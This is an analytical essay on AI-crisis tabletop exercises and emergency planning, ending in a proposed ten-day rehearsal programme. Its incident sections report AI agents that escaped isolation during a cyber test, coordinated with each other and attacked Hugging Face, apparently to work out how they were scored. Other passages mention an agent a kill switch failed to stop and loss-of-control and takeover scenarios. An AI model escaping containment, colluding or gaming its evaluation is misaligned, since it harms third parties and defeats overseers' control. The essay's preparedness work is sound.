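In the *Two Moonshots* scenario, American intelligence reports that China will spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company claims that it has crossed a threshold for AGI and asks for government support. Neither event is an attack. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that over six runs, players struggled to judge whether either claim was true. Those more worried about falling behind China wanted to slow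 China down or speed America up, while those more worried about threats to humanity would have given up some advantage for an understanding with Beijing. Better command and communication would not settle this disagreement, because the players wanted different things.

RAND also ran six sessions of *Cyber Surprise* in 2025. *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, an account of the results in the newsletter *Faster, Please!*, describes a fictional Chinese AI system that finds and repairs faults in software. American spies begin to lose access to Chinese networks. Over the following week, cyberattacks hit American banks, manufacturers and telecommunications, and Taiwan suffers disruption as a typhoon approaches. The evidence suggests that Beijing is responsible but is not conclusive, and the attacker could also be a third party or an AI system that its operators no longer control. Many players nevertheless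 favoured aggressive measures, including sabotage of the Chinese system, because they feared losing the chance to act. Their haste is the most worrying result in the series, since they did not know who had attacked.

In the *Viral Uplift* scenario, someone accidentally releases a virus made with the help of AI, a pandemic follows, and several states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises with 119 officials, analysts and subject experts. Players disagreed on whether AI merely amplifies existing biological threats or changes them fundamentally, and on whether to restrict the AI models or go after the people who might misuse them. Above all, they wanted better disease surveillance and early warning, much the same conclusion British officials could have reached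 after Exercise Alice.

RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* covers seven games played between June 2025 and April 2026 by former federal officials, law students, academics and RAND researchers. In the games, China runs an influence campaign that exploits Americans' anger about AI and lost jobs, then escalates to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. Players could not tell protest from foreign interference in time to respond. State and local officials might face such a campaign first, without clear communication with federal agencies. The players thought the hostile messages worked because their audience already distrusted the government and AI companies. If so, better crisis messaging would help only a little, because officials would need to have earned trust beforehand.

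The economic exercises are the least like an emergency. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* draws on 26 games held between April 2025 and May 2026 with people from government, business and civil society. In nearly every game, players warned that AI could displace workers faster than retraining or unemployment systems could respond. They also pointed out that income tax revenue would fall just as demand for public spending rose. RAND recommends emergency spending powers that take effect once job losses pass a set threshold. A legislature would have to approve these powers long before the crisis.

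Two further RAND reports combine results from several scenarios. *Infinite Potential—Insights On Artificial Intelligence Loss of Control Across Five Scenarios* covers 26 games, and *Infinite Potential—Insights from the European Games* covers 17 that took place in Europe or used European scenarios. The business and civil society scenario, for example, appears in both 26-game reports, so adding up the numbers from all these reports would probably count some games twice.

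### European officials and a fictional model

On 1 July 2026 RAND's European branch, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI) and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, published *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026). It reports the results of three exercises with senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each session, 15 to 20 officials played cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals are using FlowGPT, a fictional AI model whose developer has government backing, for large-scale cyberattacks. In the second turn, a competitor releases an equally capable model that anyone can download and that has few safeguards.

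The exercise changes between turns much as Borell and Eriksson recommend. Ministers can put pressure on FlowGPT's developer in the first turn but not in the second, although the attacks are of the same kind. This gave the officials a chance to see which of their measures depended on having a company to call.

The participants spent a good deal of time debating whether they faced a national crisis or a routine problem, and concluded that governments should agree on thresholds in advance. They had no independent way to assess the model, so they relied on the developer's account of the model's risks. Acting against the developer would also have meant admitting that the government had backed the wrong project. They preferred giving specific, practical advice to the organisations most at risk over issuing a general warning or staying silent.

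### Other exercises

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes a single simulation, held in Washington on 8 April 2025. It began with ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a leading AI company, followed by signs of foreign interference, weaknesses in infrastructure and the possibility that China had achieved AGI. Participants played China and American agencies such as the CIA and the State Department. The institute concluded that current crisis responses might not suit the speed and ambiguity of AI threats, but it published no account of what the teams decided. One participant, Peter Huang, said that there was "no plan, no manual" for such events and that a comprehensive one seemed impossible to write. He thought such workshops were a valuable starting point, which is roughly the generalists' position.

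In 2024 the US cyber agency, CISA, held two tabletop exercises with AI companies, federal agencies and international participants. According to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, the aim was to find out what companies and governments should tell one another when an incident involves an AI system. The second exercise tested a draft playbook for such incidents with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure, whereas Hurricane Pam's planners never got as far as testing their draft.

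*Red Kraken*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, describes an exercise held on 21 July 2026 with members of two committees of the US House of Representatives. The scenario was a crisis over Taiwan in 2027. CSIS had an AI agent trained on Chinese military doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations play the Chinese side. Each side divided a limited number of tokens among ten possible targets, five in traditional transport and five connected with AI, and won a target by having three more tokens there than the other side. The Americans spread their defences, and over three moves the agent targeted ports and then commercial logistics software that they had left exposed.

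This is one of the few AI exercises with an opponent that adapts, which fixed injects can't provide. However, the rules partly explain the result, because spreading few tokens evenly across ten targets leaves all of them weakly defended. CSIS considers the agent very effective at imitating Beijing, but one game can't establish that. An agent trained on past operations will also tend to produce similar ones.

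The US Army has also held a tabletop exercise with companies, described in DVIDS's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense*. Participants mostly looked for existing AI tools that could help the Army's cyber defenders, so they rehearsed very little crisis response.

AI companies hold their own exercises but publish little about them. According to *AI companies plot “the day after”* (2026), an Axios report republished by Ya Libnan, executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies have been privately working through what would follow a catastrophic AI event. They think the most likely event is a cyberattack that cuts off financial services, the internet, or even power and water. OpenAI said that its teams discuss a range of scenarios and do not treat them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment. Axios reported that the planning focuses on the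 public and political reaction, especially on educating members of Congress, who would write new laws after the event. Axios relied largely on unnamed insiders, so the companies may also rehearse technical responses that it did not hear about.

### Which problems recur

The scenarios range from a pandemic to mass unemployment, so problems that appear in several are better candidates for general rehearsal than problems that appear in only one. The table draws on the exercises' published findings and recommendations.

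| Problem | Where it came up |
|---|---|
| Finding out who or what caused the event | Robot Insurgency, Cyber Surprise, Societal Warfare |
| Judging what an AI system can do, without relying on its developer | Robot Insurgency, Two Moonshots, Cyber Surprise, the economic games, FlowGPT |
| Working with AI companies | Robot Insurgency, Two Moonshots, Societal Warfare, the economic games, FlowGPT |
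| Coordinating with other states | Robot Insurgency, Cyber Surprise, Societal Warfare, the economic games, FlowGPT |
| Settling who may act, and when | Societal Warfare; in part FlowGPT and Robot Insurgency |
| Informing the public or the organisations at risk | FlowGPT; two of the four Robot Insurgency runs |

Other problems arise only in particular scenarios. Players asked for disease surveillance only in Viral Uplift and brought up the tax system only in the economic games. Players of Robot Insurgency wanted rules of engagement for AI agents and some way to understand the agents' intentions. Officials in the FlowGPT exercise had to turn against a developer that their own government had funded. Players are most tempted to sabotage a rival's system in Cyber Surprise, because it is the only scenario in which they believe they are about to lose the means to do it.

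Much of the table matches Quarantelli's list of response-generated demands, which includes coordination and communication, but the second row does not. Judging an AI system came up in five different scenarios, yet nothing like it appears among the eight core functions in FEMA's 1996 guide, and a city could hold hurricane and chemical exercises for decades without practising it. It requires specialists and access to the system, and an emergency manager normally has neither. So some skills can evidently be general across AI crises but not across all emergencies.

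Uncertainty about authority comes up less often in the AI exercises than one would expect from earlier exercises such as Crimson Contagion, where it was one of the main problems. The format explains at least part of the difference. RAND puts most of its players on one committee with one chair, which largely settles the question of authority from the start. The players also recommend actions to a president and don't have to get a reluctant agency or company to carry them out.

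### One method and a small number of teams

The agreement between these reports is weaker evidence than one might expect from the number of games. Gregory Smith co-wrote the reports on Robot Insurgency, Two Moonshots, Viral Uplift and Societal Warfare. The European exercises also used RAND's method. The same analysts therefore wrote many of the scenarios and interpreted the discussions, and some of their colleagues played.

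RAND also asks its note-takers to record key issues, desired capabilities and playbooks. They note a capability or playbook even when players only imply that it would be useful. Every report finds a need for new capabilities and playbooks, which is unsurprising given this method. An evaluator with a different form might have recorded how long a group took to decide, or how many of its decisions rested on a wrong assumption.

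The designers' choice of what goes wrong affects the findings still more. Smith and colleagues withheld the attacker's identity in the first turn, then reported that players wanted to identify the attacker. That finding is not very informative by itself. Their observation that each answer about who attacked led to a response incompatible with the others is more useful, because the designers had not put it into the briefing. The FlowGPT officials likewise worried about a government-backed developer because the scenario contained one. If no designer includes a dead telephone or a minister who can't be reached, few players will notice that they depend on the telephone and the minister.

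More independent work includes a study by Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024), which draws on facilitators' experience of 43 games of *Intelligence Rising*, a scenario exercise about possible AI futures, over four years. They report that AI races are destabilising in the game, that international cooperation is crucial, and that the interests of companies and nations are hard to align. These conclusions resemble RAND's on working with companies and other states. But the game explores how AI might develop over a longer period and does not rehearse a response to one event, so it can't confirm RAND's findings about attribution or shutdowns.

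No organiser compared players with a similar group who had not played, or tested whether players of one scenario did better in another. RAND also made small changes to Robot Insurgency between runs to sharpen the discussion, so its four runs were not strict repetitions. The exercises are a good way to collect problems that experienced people think they would face, but they do not measure how much anyone learned.

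### The attack on Hugging Face

The attack took place from 11 to 13 July 2026, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, August 2026), OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably been responsible and moved to contain them. The agents were being tested on their cyber abilities and, according to CSIS, attacked Hugging Face to complete the task.

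METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the agents' behaviour separately and published its findings on 26 August 2026 in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to understand how the test would be scored.

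| | Robot Insurgency | Hugging Face, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First public or official sign | Deaths in Los Angeles and disruption across the country | The victim's own announcement, three days after the attack ended |
| Time until the cause was known | One week of game time | Nine days from the start of the attack |
| Source of the answer | A briefing to the committee | The company that was running the agents |
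| Agents' motive | Unknown | Mainly to learn how their test was scored, in METR's view |
| People who had to act first | Members of the cabinet | Staff at two companies |

Smith and colleagues anticipated the problem of attribution quite well. Their list of missing capabilities, published nine months before the attack, includes ways to trace AI agents to an owner and to tell an accident from a deliberate attack. Between 16 and 20 July, Hugging Face and the public did not know who owned the agents or whether the attack was deliberate. The exercise was wrong about where the answer would come from. Players wanted the government to build its own means of attribution, but in July the company that had caused the problem held the evidence. The victim announced the attack four days before that company connected it with its own agents.

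The European officials came closer on this point. They had found that governments in a crisis depend on whatever the developer chooses to share, and the report with this finding appeared ten days before the attack. The Institute for Security and Technology was right about the setting, since its simulation also began with a possible loss of control at an AI company. CISA's two exercises had dealt with what companies should then tell one another and the government.

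None of the published scenarios begins with a safety test going wrong, a possibility that seems obvious in hindsight. Most include a hostile state or criminals. On 21 July, the day after OpenAI traced the attack, the members of Congress in the Red Kraken exercise practised defending American ports against China. A group trained on such scenarios might well have suspected a foreign government first. In Robot Insurgency, that suspicion led players towards a military response.

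The real event was also easier to explain than the fictional one because OpenAI had the agents on its own systems and METR could study their messages and reasoning. Players of Robot Insurgency wanted a psychological analysis of the agents, and METR's work shows that investigators can provide something like it. But that work appeared 37 days after OpenAI had identified the agents responsible. In the game, the agents had spread worldwide by the second turn, so a study that took five weeks would have been no use.

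These matches don't show that the designers can predict AI crises. RAND alone had nine scenarios by late 2025, and other teams had written more, so one was likely to resemble whatever happened first. The attack was also the kind that companies can stop by themselves, so it provides no evidence about the second half of Robot Insurgency, where nobody can.

### Notification, misuse and shutdown

An incident involving the online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, shows a different weakness. The access occurred on 18 June 2026, but the Australian government was not told until 10 September, 84 days later. In RAND's and the European exercises, players learn of the crisis while it is still going on, because the exercise can't begin until somebody briefs them. None of the scripts delays the briefing by weeks or has players respond to an incident that ended long ago. But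 ministers can't use what they have rehearsed if nobody tells them about the incident. Governments can decide who must report what, to whom and by when without predicting the next incident, and the same question arises with a flood or a chemical leak.

The FlowGPT scenario has a partial counterpart in South Korea. Axios reported that a hacker from China had allegedly used Chinese AI models, including DeepSeek's, to steal data from tens of thousands of bank customers. According to the security firm CrowdStrike, the hacker also asked Anthropic's Claude Code for help in finding places to sell the data. The European exercise distinguished a developer whom ministers can pressure from a model that anyone can download. The South Korean case apparently involved both, with the developer in the United States and the downloadable models from China. It also raises the officials' question about thresholds,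 because breaches at two banks are serious for the customers but hardly amount to a national emergency.

Players of Robot Insurgency doubted that the government could switch off dangerous systems selectively, and some wanted shutdown switches built physically into the machines. The little evidence so far supports their doubts. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* mentions a startup that paused its tests after a "kill switch" failed to stop an agent, but gives no details. Axios reported that experts question whether anyone could turn off every AI system, and noted that many downloadable models are already available. Turning off every system would be much harder than switching off one company's test, as happened in July.

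Nobody has shown that any of these exercises improved the response to a real incident. Smith and colleagues describe their 50 players as officials and analysts, and list no category for AI company staff, who had to notice, trace and stop the Hugging Face attack. CISA included companies in its exercises, but it is unknown whether any participants were on duty in July 2026. The companies' own planning, as far as Axios could describe it, deals with Congress and the public after a disaster, whereas in July the victim had to find out whose agents had attacked it.

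## How to rehearse for an AI crisis of unknown form

In the incidents of 2026, people were slow to notice what had happened, explain it and tell the government. Any AI crisis would require some of that work, and distinguishing response-generated from hazard-generated demands helps to show which parts. The table crosses five possible forms of crisis with seven functions. Its entries are untested inferences from the exercises, incidents and published proposals.

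| Function | Loss of control | Misuse | Theft of model weights | Confrontation between states | Economic shock | Does it recur? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting | Logs at the AI company | Victims' reports, records of users | Signs of intrusion, intelligence | Intelligence | Payroll and market data | In all five, from different sources |
| Attributing | Which system, and whose | Which person, with which model | Which thief | Which state, or an accident | Whether AI is the cause | In all five |
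| Deciding who is in charge | Perhaps a cyber agency | Police or health ministry | Intelligence agencies | Head of government | Finance ministry | In all five, with a different lead |
| Warning the public | What to stop using | How to protect oneself | Seldom urgent | Hard to do without causing alarm | Where to get help | In most |
| Contacting rival states | If the systems cross borders | If attackers or victims are abroad | If a state is the suspect | Essential | Mainly to steady markets | In most |
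| Restricting a system or its computing power | Essential | Possible if a company runs the model | Difficult once thieves have a copy | May look like a hostile act | Little use | Mainly in two |
| Restoring services | Once the system is safely off | After an attack | Seldom needed at first | After sabotage | Payments and benefits | In most |

Detecting a crisis, attributing it, deciding who is in charge and contacting rival states are response-generated demands, meaning that the response creates them rather than the hazard. They correspond to what Dynes, Quarantelli and Kreps called continuing assessment, control and authority, communication, and coordination. Dynes, Quarantelli and Kreps classed warning the public and restoring services as demands that the hazard creates, but these also recur across crises, as FEMA's argument about similar effects would predict. Restricting a system is the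 only task that belongs mainly to particular forms of crisis.

The same function can require different skills in different crises, which was also the weakness of GAO's count of shared capabilities. OpenAI could trace the July attack because the agents were on its own systems. After a theft, intelligence officers would do most of the tracing, and in an economic shock economists might argue for a year about whether AI was the cause. Only a few skills carry over between these cases, namely knowing whom to ask, looking for other explanations, and holding back measures that make sense under only one explanation.

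The general skill of restoring services as fast as possible is useful after a storm but could do harm in an AI crisis. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) warns that if operators lift the restrictions on a hostile AI system before they have removed the threat, the danger may return almost in full. A team that had practised only on storms might reconnect the networks too soon.

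### Where the existing proposals lean

In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) wrote three detailed scenarios for the US government: an AI system that speeds up AI research until its developer loses control, a foreign power that steals a model's weights, and a published model that helps people make biological weapons. For each one, they asked how officials would learn of the threat, how the news would reach senior people, and what anyone could do about it. They think it is easier to prepare for "specific scenarios than vague notions of risk".

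Most of Wasil and colleagues' ten recommendations would nevertheless help in all three scenarios. These include regular interviews with AI company employees, a hotline whose staff can recognise an AI emergency, inspectors inside the companies, emergency drills and a clear division of work between agencies. Only the advice to protect model weights and to write plans for particular scenarios is clearly specific. Wasil and colleagues thus reached general measures by working through particular cases, which is how Borell thought people generalise.

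They also describe two obstacles that exercise designers tend to skip. A junior official may receive a worrying report and not know whom to tell, or a senior official may hear the report but dismiss it, lacking the background to see why faster AI research should be a security matter. RAND's cabinet exercises begin after both obstacles have been overcome, with the committee already assembled.

In the scenarios about stolen and published weights, Wasil and colleagues focus mostly on prevention, because nobody can get the weights back afterwards. An exercise that opened after the theft would therefore start too late, as Exercise Cygnus did.

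*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, RAND, 2025) covers a single form of crisis, but much of what it found applies to others. It found that governments and companies had no common way to analyse a loss of control, did not agree on the best warning signs, and had set no clear threshold for an emergency response. Somani and colleagues want AI companies to write escalation protocols, which set out who must be told what and when, and to rehearse them regularly. They also want governments to consider making incident reporting compulsory. Both measures would also help after a theft or a case of misuse. Their advice on containment is more specific to loss of control, because they doubt that ordinary cyber defences would be enough against an AI system that had escaped control.

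A threshold needs a scale, such as the one in the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk*. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in systems already in use. Level 4 includes widespread incidents, signs that a system is concealing its strategy, and measurable harm. At level 5, corrective measures no longer work. The July attack is hard to place on it because the agents came from a test, not a product in use, yet they harmed another company. Officials who tried to agree on the attack's level would quickly find out whether they interpret the scale the same way.

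Gruetzemacher's framework is the most specific of the proposals because it divides incidents by cause. An *accidental* loss of control can occur when many AI systems interact faster than people can oversee them. For this he recommends *circuit breakers*, automatic cut-offs that engineers install beforehand, like the rules that halt share trading when prices fall too fast. In an *adversarial* loss of control, a system works against the people trying to control it. For this he recommends that officials authorise measures step by step, from isolating one system to shutting down networks, and keep each in place until they have verified that the threat is gone.

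The distinction is sensible, but responders can use it only if they know which case they face, and Gruetzemacher sets aside detection, verification and international coordination. He also notes that closely connected systems can behave in ways that resemble deliberate action. Responders would therefore have to act for some time without a diagnosis, like the players of Robot Insurgency. His advice on resilience is more general. He wants countries to secure food, medicine and power supplies, partly because leaders will be more willing to order a shutdown if they know people can survive it.

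Chatham House, a research institute in London, leans towards general preparation. It thinks that pure improvisation would be too slow and that governments should draft agreements before a crisis. Its example is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which phases down HFCs, a group of chemicals, under the treaty that protects the ozone layer. A full draft existed years before governments were willing to adopt it. The example makes the idea look somewhat easier than it is, because those negotiators knew which chemicals they wanted to restrict, whereas nobody knows what an emergency agreement on AI would have to cover. Chatham House proposes settling a draft's scope and main obligations early and writing the rest as modules, so that governments can pick those that fit the crisis. It also wants emergency powers, such as demanding data from a company or temporarily restricting a system, that take effect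 under defined conditions and are subject to court review.

The Center for a New American Security, an American think tank, similarly asked the federal government to build its capacity to notice and analyse new AI risks, adapt policy quickly, and respond to incidents (CNAS, 2025). China appears to combine general and scenario-specific planning. According to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), it classes AI security incidents alongside natural disasters, and a national technical committee issued a separate emergency guide for generative AI services in September 2025. FEMA's 1996 guide had much the same structure, with a general plan and additions for particular hazards.

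### A programme of ten exercise days

The programme below is an inference from the evidence on disasters, training and AI exercises. No government has tried it. It assumes a national government that can spare ten days in a year and get the main AI companies to take part.

| Day | Exercise | Main evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unannounced call-out: staff must reach the people who would decide, in ministries, AI companies and abroad | Failed calls on 11 September; the Australian government's 84-day wait for news of the Medicare incident |
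| 2 | Joint exercise: AI agents escape from a company's safety test | The attack on Hugging Face |
| 3 | Drill: switch off one system without cutting off the services that need it | Players' doubts about selective shutdown; missing buses and drivers in Katrina |
| 4 | Joint exercise: criminals attack banks with a model that anyone can download | The second turn of the FlowGPT exercise; the South Korean data thefts |
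| 5 | Drill: judge what an unfamiliar model can do, without its developer's help | The same need in five different AI scenarios |
| 6 | Joint exercise: a warning of theft that turns into a confrontation between states | Hasty responses in Cyber Surprise |
| 7 | Drill: issue emergency legal orders | The missing authority to fire, which a 1998 exercise had exposed |
| 8 | Joint exercise: sudden job losses and falling markets | RAND's economic games |
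| 9 | Secret scenario, unknown to participants and trainers | Laboratory tests on new tasks; the South Korean exercise on an unidentified disease |
| 10 | Repeat of whatever failed earlier in the year | 14 of 22 lessons from Cygnus still incomplete in 2020 |

In all four joint exercises (days 2, 4, 6 and 8), participants have to find the cause, settle who leads, inform the public and decide whom to call abroad, but the events have little else in common. Variation theory suggests that people learn which features matter by seeing them change. For example, participants have a company to call in the first scenario but may not in the second. The economic shock differs most from the others, because there is nothing to switch off and the finance ministry leads. Governments need not write all of this from scratch, since RAND has run games on scenarios as different as Cyber Surprise and the geopolitics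 of energy on the Korean peninsula.

Using all ten exercise days for one form of crisis would be reasonable only if that form were much more likely than the others, as the toy model showed, and nobody can defend such an estimate for AI. If intelligence agencies learned that a particular theft was likely, the government should move some of the days for general exercises to rehearsing that theft.

Organisers should also disrupt the plan in every joint exercise. At nine on Day 6, an employee of an AI company might call a junior official at the cyber agency to say that a stranger has been asking colleagues how they store the model's weights. The official has to decide whether this matters and find somebody with the power to act. At ten the company's usual contact stops answering. At eleven thieves copy the weights, unless participants have already persuaded the company to lock down the data centre.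 In that case the theft fails and the afternoon goes differently. Otherwise, the evidence at noon points to a rival state. At two it points to an employee who sold the weights to criminals, and anyone who has already threatened the rival state must deal with its reply.

In the last hour, the team repeats the morning with one change, such as the rival government telephoning first. Losing the company contact is a perturbation because participants must find another route to the same information. The lockdown gives early decisions consequences, so participants can learn from their mistakes. Assessors would record how long the warning took to reach someone with authority and how many decisions were based on blaming the wrong culprit.

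The drills cover tasks that people can't work out on the spot. On day 3 engineers would list what they think depends on a real but unimportant system in a data centre, switch it off, and see what else stops working. Players in the RAND games could only say they doubted such a shutdown would work. On day 5 evaluators would receive a model they had never seen and have six hours to tell a minister what it can do. Somani and colleagues point out that models may behave differently in tests than in use, so the evaluators should also have to say what their tests could have missed.

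On day 7, government lawyers would take Chatham House's list of emergency powers and try to issue each order under existing law, while a retired judge challenged them. Practice can't create a missing legal power, so any order they couldn't issue would go to the legislature as a proposal. Britain and the United States might find quite different gaps.

For day 9, a small outside group should write the scenario and run the exercise. If the trainers knew the scenario, they would teach to it, perhaps without meaning to, and good results would be weak evidence of readiness for an unlisted crisis. The group should hide the cause from participants, as the South Korean organisers did in 2019. Outsiders have blind spots too, and none of the published AI scenarios began with a failed safety test. The group could therefore draw on ideas that the government's planners rejected as unrealistic, if someone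 has kept a list of them.

Day 10 has no new scenario. Participants repeat the tasks that went worst to see whether the repairs have worked. This is of little use unless the government assigns and pays for the repairs during the year. It should also publish a record within three months of each exercise, listing every fault, who is responsible for correcting it, the deadline and whether the work is finished. Officials failed to act on known faults before Katrina, Covid-19 and the Manchester bombing. A public list does not force anyone to act, but it would have let people see which actions from Exercise Alice were unassigned.

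The exact division of days is a matter of judgement, and someone who gave more weight to technical tasks could defend five drills and three joint exercises. The order matters a little more. Trainers should begin disrupting the routine in the first joint exercise, because the drone research suggests that teams change their habits most easily while they are still learning. Exercises five weeks apart would also fall within the eight to eleven weeks over which those crews are known to have kept their advantage. Ten days a year will strain a small staff, so the British objection about cost has some merit, but five of those days are calls, drills or repeats that need fewer people.

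### Objections to carrying over the lessons of disasters

An AI crisis may move faster than people can coordinate. If AI agents crashed a payment system in four minutes, for example, no committee could meet in time to respond. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some accidents are inevitable in systems so complex and tightly connected that failures combine in unforeseen ways and leave no time to intervene. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) builds on this argument and expects AI agents, which act quickly and unpredictably, to cause more such accidents.

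In that case people have to decide beforehand, by setting the limits at which a circuit breaker trips. An exercise can then rehearse the hours that follow, when someone must find out why it tripped, whom it has cut off and when to reset it. In the events seen so far, speed has also mattered less than the objection suggests. The July attack lasted three days, and OpenAI needed another week to connect it with its own agents, so most of the lost time was human delay that practice might shorten. The objection holds for a crisis that is both very fast and very large. Gruetzemacher thinks automatic cut-offs are generally unsuitable for shutting down power or production on a wide scale because a false alarm would do so much damage, but people would be too slow to act instead. He mentions possible exceptions in extreme cases, but no exercise programme solves this problem.

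Past disasters may also be a poor guide to an opponent that adapts. Most research on emergency response concerns floods, fires and earthquakes, which do not adapt to what responders do. A thief, a rival state or a hostile AI system might, and could also read the public record of faults. If an attacker could exploit a weakness, the government should show it to a parliamentary committee in private and publish it only once it has been repaired. In at least two of the joint exercises, people or AI systems should play the opponent and choose their own moves, as in CSIS's Red Kraken game.

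Gruetzemacher argues that thorough preparation would itself deter a hostile AI system, since a takeover would be harder to plan. This is speculative, because nobody knows how such a system would weigh the risk. The disaster evidence is still useful for understanding how responders themselves perform. The hijackers on 11 September planned around the defenders, but the response failed partly because the aviation agency and the military could not get the right people onto one call. Findings about the public's trust and helpfulness are less safe to apply here, since an opponent may try to destroy both.

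Secrecy is a more practical obstacle. Chatham House observes that companies hold most of the information about how their AI systems behave and fail. Companies also compete with one another and do much of their crisis planning in private. Chatham House expects it to be hard to persuade them to adopt joint protocols, and suggests anonymous or combined reports where firms won't share details. For most of the programme, however, companies could keep the workings of their models private and would only have to supply a duty officer who answers the telephone, knows what the company can switch off and has the authority to do it.

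The law can compel AI companies to do more, such as give regulators a contact they can reach at night. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic devoted nearly a third of its share-offering prospectus to existential risks to humanity. A company that can describe the risk to investors at such length can presumably provide that contact.

Rival states will share less than companies do. In September 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, published shortly before their next meeting in November, quotes the investor Stephen Wu, who asked whether the text defines an incident and who sits at each end of the channel. It also quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who thought it unclear how either government would assure the other that AI agents in its infrastructure were not a deliberate attack.

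The United States and China could practise communicating in a crisis without exchanging secrets. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, want the two governments to form a habit of talking beforehand. On day 1 each side could send the other a test message and time the reply. They could also agree on the wording of a message that says, in effect, "these agents are ours and we did not send them", and on the evidence to send with it. Beijing might still not believe the message, but officials would not have to draft it during the crisis.

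One risk of a detailed scenario is that people mistake it for a real event. *A Simulated War Must Never Become A Real Military Order*, in Eurasia Review, recounts that on 9 November 1979 someone at the American air defence headquarters mistakenly sent a recorded missile-attack scenario beyond the building, and fighters took off to meet an attack that did not exist. Officers discovered the mistake in less than six minutes. The article mainly warns that an AI assistant could summarise an invented event, a second could pass on the summary without the word "exercise", and a commander could take the two reports as independent confirmation. Organisers can reduce the risk by marking every message with a label that survives copying, and by giving participants passwords that expire when the exercise ends.

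Exercises can also mislead officials gradually, by leading them to expect the event they rehearsed. British planners came to expect influenza, and a team that has spent years preparing for Chinese cyberattacks may mistake a company's failed safety test for one. The remedy is to rehearse more scenarios, including some in which the obvious suspect is innocent.

A scenario could also give readers dangerous ideas, especially about biological weapons. Testing the programme's functions seldom requires that kind of technical detail. In their scenario, Wasil and colleagues write that a model has made a biological weapon easier to build, but they don't name a pathogen or a method. That is enough to test whether a warning reaches the health ministry. Specialists who need the technical content can rehearse separately and keep their notes classified.

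The hardest objection to answer is that exercises can reassure people without preparing them. A pandemic readiness board reassured Matt Hancock, then went a year without meeting. The disaster plans that Clarke calls fantasy documents also reassured the public. After ten days of AI exercises, ministers will be tempted to tell parliament that the country is ready, and participants' questionnaire answers will support that claim.

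The secret scenario makes a failure on day 9 hard to present as success, and the public record keeps unfinished repairs visible. Agencies can still protect themselves by recording only faults that are easy to fix, so an auditor from outside the government should choose which repairs to check on day 10 and publish the results, including the failures. If Jackson is right that damaging but limited AI accidents will become common, investigators will soon also be able to check exercises against real incidents by comparing how long agencies took in each.
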